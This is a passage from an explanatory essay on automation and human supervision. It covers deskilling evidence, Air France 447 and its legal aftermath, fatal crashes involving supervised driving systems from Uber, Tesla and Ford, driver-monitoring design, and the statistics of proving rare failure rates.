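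Research on drivers addresses loss over time more directly, though with even fewer people. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 young adults in Montreal who drove regularly. They looked for objects in virtual mazes surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees. The researchers then rearranged the choices or hid the landmarks to see whether people had learned the layout or only a sequence of turns. Those who had used satellite navigation for more hours in their lifetime had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way.

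A single round of tests can't show whether GPS use or a poor sense of direction came first, since people who get lost easily have more reason to use GPS. About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the participants, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime had declined more steeply. The researchers argue that GPS caused the decline, because the heavier users did not feel they had a poor sense of direction to begin with.

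This is weak support for a causal claim. The follow-up was unplanned, most of the original group had moved away or couldn't be reached, and participants estimated their own hours of GPS use. Nobody assigned them to use it more or less, so something else could have affected both their navigation habits and their memory. *How is GPS used?* summarizes other studies that found that people who depend more on GPS rate their sense of direction as poorer. There is firmer evidence that guided travellers remember their route less well, but that is different from losing the ability to learn routes.

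Medicine has supplied the largest of these studies. During a colonoscopy a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) asked what happened in four Polish centres when experienced doctors worked without this help, before and after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the figures:

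| Colonoscopies without AI | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| In the three months before AI arrived | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| In the three months after | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |

The drop of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 10.5 points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences. The drop matters to patients because a missed adenoma may become a cancer.

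But the study compared two periods and was not a randomized trial. As the review points out, differences in the patients, the season or some other trend may have affected the results. Only 19 doctors took part, all in one country. The change was also surprisingly fast for a loss of skill, since an experienced doctor is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. If AI was responsible, perhaps the doctors had got used to searching less actively, which would resemble complacency and might be easier to reverse than lost skill.

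AI assistance during training might have the opposite effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI got better results when they later worked independently. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent or teaching could explain the results. Still, a tool that points out what beginners have overlooked could plausibly teach them to see it.

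Together, the studies suggest that skill loss is likely enough to test for, but they don't establish how large it is or how fast it happens. A better experiment would randomly assign airline pilots to either extra hand-flying or their usual flying for a year, then surprise both groups with the same failure.

### Flying became much safer anyway

Airline travel became far safer during the decades when automation spread through the cockpit. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide from 1968 to 1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022, about a 39-fold improvement. The later period includes accidents in which automation was at fault, such as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

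Automation doesn't account for all of this gain. Engines became more reliable, forecasts improved, and airlines learned from accident reports and trained crews to work together. Systems that warn pilots but don't fly the aircraft, such as terrain alarms, also helped. Jets with computer-enforced flight limits like the A330's have had fewer fatal losses of control than the previous generation, but they are also newer in every other respect.

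Even so, skill loss would have to cause an enormous number of deaths to cancel an improvement of this size, and the accident record shows no such toll. Flight 447 lost a protection that works on every normal flight and that a less automated airliner would never have had. The accident supports preparing pilots for the rare flight on which the automation stops, but it is a poor argument for removing the automation.

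### What changed in training

Air France replaced its remaining old airspeed probes within eleven days of the crash, and the European regulator, EASA, soon banned that model from the A330 and A340. In 2010 EASA also told crews that if unreliable airspeed readings disconnected the autopilot, they should not reconnect it until the readings had been consistent for 30 seconds.

The BEA recommended regular practice in hand-flying near a stall, including at high altitude, and training exercises that surprise the crew. It also asked regulators to consider a display of the wings' angle to the airflow, which the pilots of flight 447 could not see directly, and to review the rule that silenced the stall warning at low speeds.

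Regulators adopted much of the training advice. From 2016 EASA required airlines to include *upset recovery* in pilots' recurrent training, which means practising how to bring an aircraft back from an extreme attitude or a stall. From late 2019 it also required this training for new commercial pilots. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule in 2013 that gave airlines until March 2019 to train pilots in full stalls, upset recovery and hand-flying without reliable airspeed. The main reason for the rule was another 2009 crash, near Buffalo, New York, in which the captain also pulled back when the stall warning came on. The FAA separately encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions are suitable. In the standard stall drill, pilots now lower the nose first, whereas earlier training stressed full thrust and losing as little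 height as possible.

Evidence that this works comes mainly from simulators and suggests that how pilots practise matters. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, gave 18 airline pilots familiar emergencies, including a stall. The pilots responded well when an emergency came as it does in training, but more slowly and less consistently when it came unexpectedly. In a small experiment by Landman and colleagues (2018), pilots who had practised with varied and unpredictable failures coped better with a new surprise than those who had practised a fixed set.

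Nobody appears to have shown that the new rules have reduced accidents. Airliners now crash so rarely from loss of control that a few years with fewer fatal crashes could easily be luck. The case for the training rests on the simulator results and on its low cost compared with losing an airliner. Regulators should keep testing crews with surprises they haven't rehearsed, because a drill that everyone expects would reproduce the weakness the BEA found.

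### The criminal case

French courts have disagreed about whether the pilots were to blame or the companies that built the aircraft and trained them. According to the chronology from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), investigating judges dismissed the case against Airbus and Air France in 2019, an appeal chamber sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. The trial court found some imprudent errors but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

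On May 21, 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal and convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each €225,000, the maximum but a trivial sum for either company. *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), the court's summary of its findings, lists four faults by Airbus: it provided no message explaining the origin of the failure, had not introduced the new stall recovery procedure, underestimated the seriousness of blocked probes, and was slow to inform airlines. The court found that Air France had trained its pilots inadequately and made too little use of its own crews' reports of similar events in 2008 and 2009.

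The BEA's evidence supports much of this, especially on the missing message and the training. The seriousness rating is more contested. Airbus had classed the failure as "major", and the court held that the next category up, "hazardous", would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft. After the accident, EASA's test pilots tried the failure in a simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. But they presumably knew the probes were about to be blocked, unlike the crew of flight 447.

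The court also called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). That is harder to reconcile with the BEA's investigation, which listed the pilots' inputs among the causes, although the BEA does not assign blame. The court relied on experts who thought the crew could still have recovered at 35,000 feet, while the BEA thought it was probably too late by the time the captain returned, at about that height.

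Both companies said they would appeal the conviction, Newsday (2026) reported. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews how judges applied the law but does not retry the facts.

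## Cars that drive while a person supervises

A driver who supervises an automated car usually has no training for the job, does it alone and may have three seconds to respond, whereas the professionally trained pilots of flight 447 had a colleague in the next seat and more than four minutes.

Tesla calls its basic supervised driving system Autopilot. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system also makes turns and handles junctions. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. Such features are now common. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites a study of nine large carmakers in which 54% of cars from the 2023 model year had lane centring.

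Many of the failures the driver has to catch come without a warning. The A330's autopilot sounded an alarm when it disconnected, but a car that hasn't detected a parked lorry can't warn the driver about it, so it continues at the set speed.

### The takeover budget

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who needs 3 seconds to respond covers 90 metres before the car starts to slow down. The full distance needed to stop is

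stopping distance = v × t + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t is the time before braking starts and a is the deceleration. Hard braking on a dry road gives about 8 metres per second squared, which adds 56 metres.

| Driver | Time before braking | Distance before braking | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, ready to brake | 1 second | 30 m | 86 m |
| Needs 3 seconds to respond | 3 seconds | 90 m | 146 m |
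| Looks away until an alert at 3 seconds, then needs 3 more | 6 seconds | 180 m | 236 m |
| Looks away until an alert at 5 seconds, then needs 3 more | 8 seconds | 240 m | 296 m |

The three-second response time is only an assumption. Someone absorbed in a phone may need longer, and swerving can take less room than stopping. But traffic often leaves the driver less time than an empty road would. At 30 metres per second, a car two seconds behind another is 60 metres back. If the car in front swerves round a stationary vehicle at the last moment, the driver behind may first see the obstacle from not much more than 60 metres away. A driver who takes 3 seconds to respond hits it at full speed.

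### An Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber intended the system to become driverless, so it was not a Level 2 product, but the operator in the driver's seat had to supervise it, as a Tesla owner does. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

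The software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane. But whenever it assigned an object a new type, it discarded the previous positions, so it lost the evidence that Herzberg was moving sideways.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
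| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the prediction failed. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

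With 1.2 seconds left, only very hard braking could have prevented the collision. Uber worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before braking that hard, so the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The car did not alert the operator when this pause began. When the second was up, braking within the software's limit could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard only to make a crash less severe. The system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

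The operator looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Records from a video service show that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone.

An attentive driver could probably have stopped before hitting Herzberg. When the radar first detected her, the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. Even a driver who took 3 seconds to respond would have needed about 85 metres to stop. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

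Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's own radar. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. With the braking on, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, got broadly similar results with a real car and a moving dummy.

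Uber thus relied on the operator to handle emergencies, while the operator relied on the car to drive. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The fleet's record gave little warning, since another vehicle had struck the Uber in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators that could have shown how often they looked away, but it made little use of them for supervision.

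After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object's classification changes, accounts for jaywalking, and brakes even when it can't prevent a collision. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on.

### A Tesla on Highway 101

Five days after Herzberg's death, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot drove into the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California, and killed its driver, who was on his way to work. There, an exit lane splits off to the left of the highway, and a widening triangle of pavement separates it from the through lanes. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), Autopilot's vision software failed to follow the lane correctly and steered the car into the triangle.

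In the last five seconds before the crash, the cruise control accelerated the car from about 63 mph to nearly 71, towards the speed the driver had set. The car gave no collision warning and didn't brake, because Tesla had designed those functions to recognize vehicles, and the object ahead was a crash cushion.

The driver neither steered nor braked. His phone logs show that a strategy game was the active application when the car crashed, and that he had played it at about the same time every morning that week. The earlier trips had presumably gone well, and that kind of experience produces automation complacency.

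Tesla's check on his attention was very weak. The car detected small turning forces on the steering wheel and treated them as a sign that the driver was attentive. On a divided highway at that speed, behind another car, it showed the first visual warning after three minutes without such a force. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 5.4 km in that time.

The NTSB blamed the system's limitations and the driver's distraction, and said Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver had contributed. It also found that the driver would most likely have survived if California had repaired the crash cushion, which another car had wrecked eleven days earlier.

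### Autopilot's recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 and moved to a fuller engineering analysis in 2022. By the time it closed the case in April 2024 it had analysed 956 crashes, according to Quartz. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* gives its breakdown of 467 of them:

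- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.
- In 145, the car left the road where the tyres had poor grip.

The 211 frontal crashes show that drivers miss failures they could have caught. We can't calculate a miss rate from these crashes, because nobody counted the times a driver looked up and braked. The 111 accidental disconnections are a different problem, in which the driver doesn't know whether the car is steering.

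NHTSA found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. By then, Tesla had already recalled about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on US roads, for a software update that added more prominent alerts and stricter checks on the driver. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla accepted in its December 2023 recall filing that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in certain circumstances.

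The regulator opened another investigation, into whether the update worked, on the day it closed the earlier one. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) covers whether the new controls do enough about misuse, confusion over what is switched on, and use on unsuitable roads. Updated cars had continued to crash, and the agency's preliminary tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy also required owners to opt in and was easy for drivers to reverse, so it was unlikely to work well as a safeguard against inattentive drivers.

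### Full Self-Driving in glare and fog

NHTSA's most advanced inquiry into Full Self-Driving concerns crashes in conditions that reduce visibility, such as sun glare and fog. The agency opened the inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Transport Topics reported that the agency was concerned that the system doesn't detect when its cameras' view has deteriorated, or warn the driver properly. NHTSA listed nine crashes, one of them fatal.

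Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is very few, though Tesla may have under-reported them, and the figure doesn't account for how often the cars drove in fog. The type of failure matters more than the count, because glare and fog impair the driver's eyes at the same time as the cameras.

In March 2026, an engineering analysis was one of three open inquiries into Full Self-Driving. Such an analysis usually comes before a recall but doesn't guarantee one.

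### Two BlueCruise crashes

In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing the drivers of three stopped cars. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked, even though Ford's system tracks the driver's eyes with a camera, which should have fixed much of what went wrong in Mountain View.

The NTSB found that the adaptive cruise control worked as Ford had designed it. Above 65 mph, it does not slow for a vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. At long range, radar can mistake a bridge or a road sign for a stopped car, and braking hard for a bridge could cause a rear-end crash. Emergency braking remained available, but Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems to respond reliably to a stationary car at night and at highway speed.

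Hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph, so at night, between 65 and 80 mph, the driver is the only dependable protection against hitting a stopped car. The owner's manual said that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but didn't mention the 65 mph cut-off. Few owners would have guessed it after a few thousand kilometres in which the car slowed smoothly behind moving traffic.

In San Antonio, the driver-monitoring camera recorded the last five seconds:

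| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

Ford's software sounded an alert only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and every brief glance at the road restarted the count. It classed this driver as attentive even though he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

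The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol, driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and probably using a phone. In the camera's last image, she faces forward and holds a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a stand-in driver in the same position and told him to look at a phone. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen.

Ford said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", KVIA reported. If so, cars working as designed drove into stationary vehicles without braking. The NTSB can only make recommendations. NHTSA, which can act on defects, still had its own BlueCruise investigation open at the start of April 2026, according to ArcaMax.

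### The Benavides verdict

On April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged went through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, calls the verdict the first in the US to hold Tesla liable for a wrongful death tied directly to Autopilot's operation.

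Insurance Journal (2026) reported that a federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, listed the case as pending that summer.

The appeal depends partly on how to treat a driver who was plainly at fault. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation notes that the jury held the driver primarily responsible, and argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish. The driver's responsibility doesn't clear Tesla, because a design that predictably produces inattentive drivers can be defective even though each of them is also to blame. The second argument is stronger, because punishment requires more than a defect.

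The Chamber objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry, but whatever the court decides about the damages, Tesla had notice of the problem two years before the Key Largo crash. In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to stop drivers from using these systems in conditions they weren't designed for. Tesla itself said in its instructions that its automatic steering was for divided highways without cross traffic.

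### What happens to attention over weeks

Crash investigations cover the worst cases. To learn how ordinary owners behave, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, has put cameras in cars and recorded people's everyday driving.

In a four-week trial published in 2021, the institute and researchers at MIT followed 20 volunteers, half of whom had a car with lane centring. By the end of the month, the drivers using lane centring were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was very small, but the direction of the change matches the laboratory findings on complacency.

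The NTSB summarizes several later studies. In one, drivers whose system required hands on the wheel got a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. The IIHS found that they learned to respond to the warnings sooner over the weeks but did not become more attentive overall. Another study compared two generations of one carmaker's system. The later version could steer for longer without interruption, and its drivers spent considerably more time doing other things, much as Bainbridge would have predicted.

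The IIHS also surveyed owners of systems from three manufacturers. Depending on the make, 12% to 52% were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, though none of the cars was fully self-driving. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and believed it was safer to do them then than with the system off.

### Why miles per crash mislead

Carmakers prefer to cite crash rates. Tesla regularly publishes the number of miles its cars travel per crash with driver assistance on, next to a much lower figure for US drivers in general. This comparison is weak evidence for several reasons.

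Drivers use these systems mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose that everyone, with or without automation, has one crash per 4 million miles on highways and one per million elsewhere. If drivers do 90% of their automated miles on highways, they average one crash per 3.1 million automated miles. If they do only 30% of their manual miles there, they average one per 1.3 million manual miles. The system appears to make driving 2.4 times safer, although in this example it has no effect on crashes.

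Cars with these systems are mostly recent and have better brakes, headlights and emergency braking than the average car on US roads, which is more than twelve years old. Their owners may also differ from the average driver in age and income.

The two sides of the comparison may also define crashes differently. A maker that counts only crashes in which an airbag inflates will report fewer than a police force that also records minor collisions. Carmakers can also count only the crashes they know about. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving supervised systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the national total, while no other maker reported more than 99. Teslas may crash more often in this mode, but they also automatically send crash data to the company. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash when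 investigators contacted it about a month later.

Finally, the published figure measures the car and driver together. If a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 miles and its driver misses 0.5% of the failures, the car will crash once in 2 million miles. That would be a respectable record for the pair, but the same software would crash 200 times as often unsupervised. The figure would stay the same if engineers made the software ten times more reliable but drivers became less attentive and missed 5% of its failures.

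A fairer test compares similar cars with and without the system. The IIHS did this with Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. All the cars had crash avoidance features such as emergency braking, but only some could also steer themselves. After adjusting for headlights and other differences, the researchers did not find a lower crash rate in the cars with the supervised system, and they concluded that it was a convenience feature.

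The study covers old systems from two makers, so it can't rule out a benefit from current ones. Comparing equipped with unequipped cars can also hide a small effect if owners rarely switch the system on. Still, the study is better evidence than any maker's raw mileage figure, and the burden of proof remains with those who say supervised automation makes driving safer.

### Keeping the driver watching

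Steering-wheel sensors have the worst record of the remedies. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that the design had let him disengage from driving for prolonged periods. These sensors can't detect where a driver is looking, and some drivers defeat them by hanging a weight on the wheel. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* calls this kind of monitoring inadequate.

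Eye tracking comes closer to measuring attention, and both BlueCruise crashes exposed faults that engineers can fix. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, gives its top ratings only to cars that meet stricter rules. These cars must alert a driver who looks away for 3 seconds, or for a total of 10 seconds in any 30, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. They must also recognize a phone held at the top of the wheel. The San Antonio driver had looked away for at least 14 seconds in 30, so a car that met these rules should have warned him. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026, while the United States has no equivalent rule.

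A camera can't detect what a driver is thinking. The NTSB cites an experiment in which some drivers noticed a hazard but expected the car to deal with it, much like the students who opened every reading but took in none of the contradictions. Better eye tracking clearly detects more distraction than a wheel sensor does, but no one has yet shown that it reduces crashes in supervised cars.

A lockout penalizes drivers who ignore the system's warnings by making the system unavailable to them. Its effectiveness depends on the sensor that monitors the driver. The Tesla in Mountain View would have locked its driver out after three audible alerts in an hour. But the first audible alert came 15 seconds after the three-minute visual alert, so a driver who nudged the wheel every three minutes would never have heard one. A lockout might work much better with a good eye tracker, because losing the feature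 is a penalty that people feel immediately. There is little direct evidence on lockouts.

Limits on the operating domain don't depend on the driver's attention. If the software allows the system to run only on mapped highways without cross traffic, it can't be steering when a lorry turns across the road. Such a limit would probably have kept Autopilot off in Williston and Key Largo. It would still have let the systems run in Mountain View, San Antonio and Philadelphia, where the roads were highways of the approved kind. A lower maximum speed would have helped more in those three cases. The NTSB concluded that at the posted 45 mph, the Ford in Philadelphia would have been more likely to warn its driver sooner or brake in time to make the crash less severe.

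Carmakers can also rely less on the driver's vigilance by improving automatic emergency braking. A US rule that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires this braking to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, in daylight and darkness. At higher speeds, the brakes only have to activate, but slowing the car can still save a life. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking 146 feet (45 metres) away. In the crash data the NTSB cites, this reduction in speed cuts the chance of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to under 1%.

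Emergency braking has much better evidence behind it than supervised steering. The person drives and the machine monitors for rare mistakes, a task that people find boring. Relying on emergency braking instead of automatic steering would mean giving up some convenience. As a compromise, a system could share the steering with the driver and hold the lane less precisely, which keeps drivers more involved, according to research that the NTSB cites.

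Carmakers can also remove the supervising role by automating more of the driving. Ford plans to launch a Level 3 system in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. If such a system gives its driver 10 seconds to take over, a car moving at 30 metres per second will travel 300 metres in that time and must handle anything it meets on the way. Waymo's taxis have no driver at all, and they have a good crash record on city streets. But supervising drivers prevent some crashes by stepping in, so a good record with a person at the wheel does not show that a car is ready to drive without one.

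## How many miles it takes to show that a failure is rare

Before regulators allow a driverless car on public roads, they would like to know how often it will kill someone. One way to test this is to drive the car a long way with a person ready to take over, and count its failures. The distance must be long because deaths are so rare, even among poor drivers, that a short test will probably include none whether or not the car is safe.

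### The rule of three

Suppose a car's severe failures come at random, independently of one another, at a constant average rate of r per mile. Statisticians call this a *Poisson process*. Cut each mile into k small steps, so that the car has a chance of r/k of failing in each one. Its chance of getting through n miles is then (1 − r/k) multiplied by itself kn times. As the steps shrink, this approaches

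chance of no failures in n miles = exp(−rn)

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

Now take a car that has driven n miles without a failure. If its true failure rate is high, it was lucky. To be 95% confident, a tester rules out every rate at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The limit is where exp(−rn) = 0.05, which gives rn = ln 20, or very nearly 3. The record therefore supports only the claim that

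r < 3/n

By the *rule of three*, a million failure-free miles support, with 95% confidence, only the claim that the car fails less than once in 333,000 miles. The 95% means that at most one in 20 cars that fail more often than this would pass the same test. It is not the probability that a car that passed is within the limit.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

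Driving 275 million miles is enough only if no one dies during the test. A single death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. A fleet twice as safe would pass 22% of the time, and one ten times as safe would still fail about one time in four.

The benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that the US death rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 and might fall further as vehicles improved, but it rose. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of about 1.34 for 2022, which lowers the requirement to about 224 million miles.

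Commercial fleets can now cover distances like these. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. But they drove those miles after release, and Kalra and Paddock asked what anyone could show beforehand.

### Why small improvements take billions of miles

Measuring a death rate takes much more driving than setting an upper limit on it. If a fleet has x deaths, chance makes that count vary by about √x, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the rate. A margin of 20% therefore takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles. Halving the margin takes four times as many miles.

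Showing a modest improvement is about as hard. Let h be the human rate and r the fleet's true rate. Kalra and Paddock's formula for the miles needed is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of passing a fleet that is no better than people to 5%. The 0.842 gives a fleet that is better an 80% chance of passing. The gap between the two rates is squared, so a small improvement takes far more miles to demonstrate than a large one. A fleet with 20% fewer deaths needs 11 billion miles, and one with 5% fewer needs 215 billion.

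| What the test must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Fleet no worse than people, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Fleet's rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Fleet 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

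Detecting a small difference in safety between a fleet and human drivers takes billions of miles, but a large improvement takes far fewer. If a fleet really has 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, an exact Poisson calculation gives an 87% chance of showing that it is safer within about 580 million miles.

### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation faced this problem decades earlier and set a much stricter standard. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by their effects and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class. A "major" failure may happen at most about once in 100,000 hours, a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one, which must be "extremely improbable", about once in a billion. European regulators use the same terms. On this scale, classing blocked probes like those on flight 447 as "hazardous" instead of "major",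 which was disputed, would make their maximum allowed rate about a hundred times lower.

The figure of one failure per billion flight hours came from a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British officials estimated that there was about one severe accident per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them. The figure is a design guideline that applies to each possible failure separately, and the FAA says it is not a target for accident rates. Meeting it is not enough, because the FAA also requires that no single failure be able to cause a catastrophe.

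Engineers can reach such figures for hardware by multiplying failure rates. If two parts each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Testing each part takes only a few hundred thousand hours. This calculation doesn't hold when the failures are not independent, as with the three airspeed probes on flight 447.

It is harder to show that failures are rare in software, because they come from design mistakes that every copy shares. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy would wait 1.1 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

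Testing would probably still take too long if testers fixed each bug as it appeared and extrapolated from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of its inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08% with six removed. If this trend continued, the program would meet the standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the experiment's six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

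Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained why debugging slows down like this in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. The bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, and those that remain cause failures less often. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Having separate teams write two versions of a program helps less than one would hope, because an input that makes one version fail is probably difficult and may well make the other fail too.

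They also worked out what someone with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure:

chance of surviving t more hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for a given time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. So for an even chance that it will run a billion hours without failing, we must already have seen it run that long without failing. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that an aircraft maker could meet such a standard and not know it until the software had been in service for a very long time.

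Regulators have mostly responded by checking how companies write the software. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, and asks for a documented development process that becomes more rigorous as the possible harm increases. That is sensible, but it doesn't yield a failure rate. British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s instead limited the reliability that could be claimed for safety-critical software to one failure in 10,000 demands, so other equipment had to provide the rest of the safety. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in 2011, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and thought their basic message still held.

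The standard for cars is much easier. At an average of 30 mph, human driving results in about one death every three million hours, roughly 300 times the rate of one per billion hours. A large fleet can eventually drive enough miles to measure that rate, if those miles remain comparable.

### When old miles stop counting

The rule of three assumes that r stays the same, but a software update can change it. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles a week and gets new software every four weeks, so each version drives 20 million miles. Twenty million miles without a death support only the claim that the death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, which is about 14 times the human rate.

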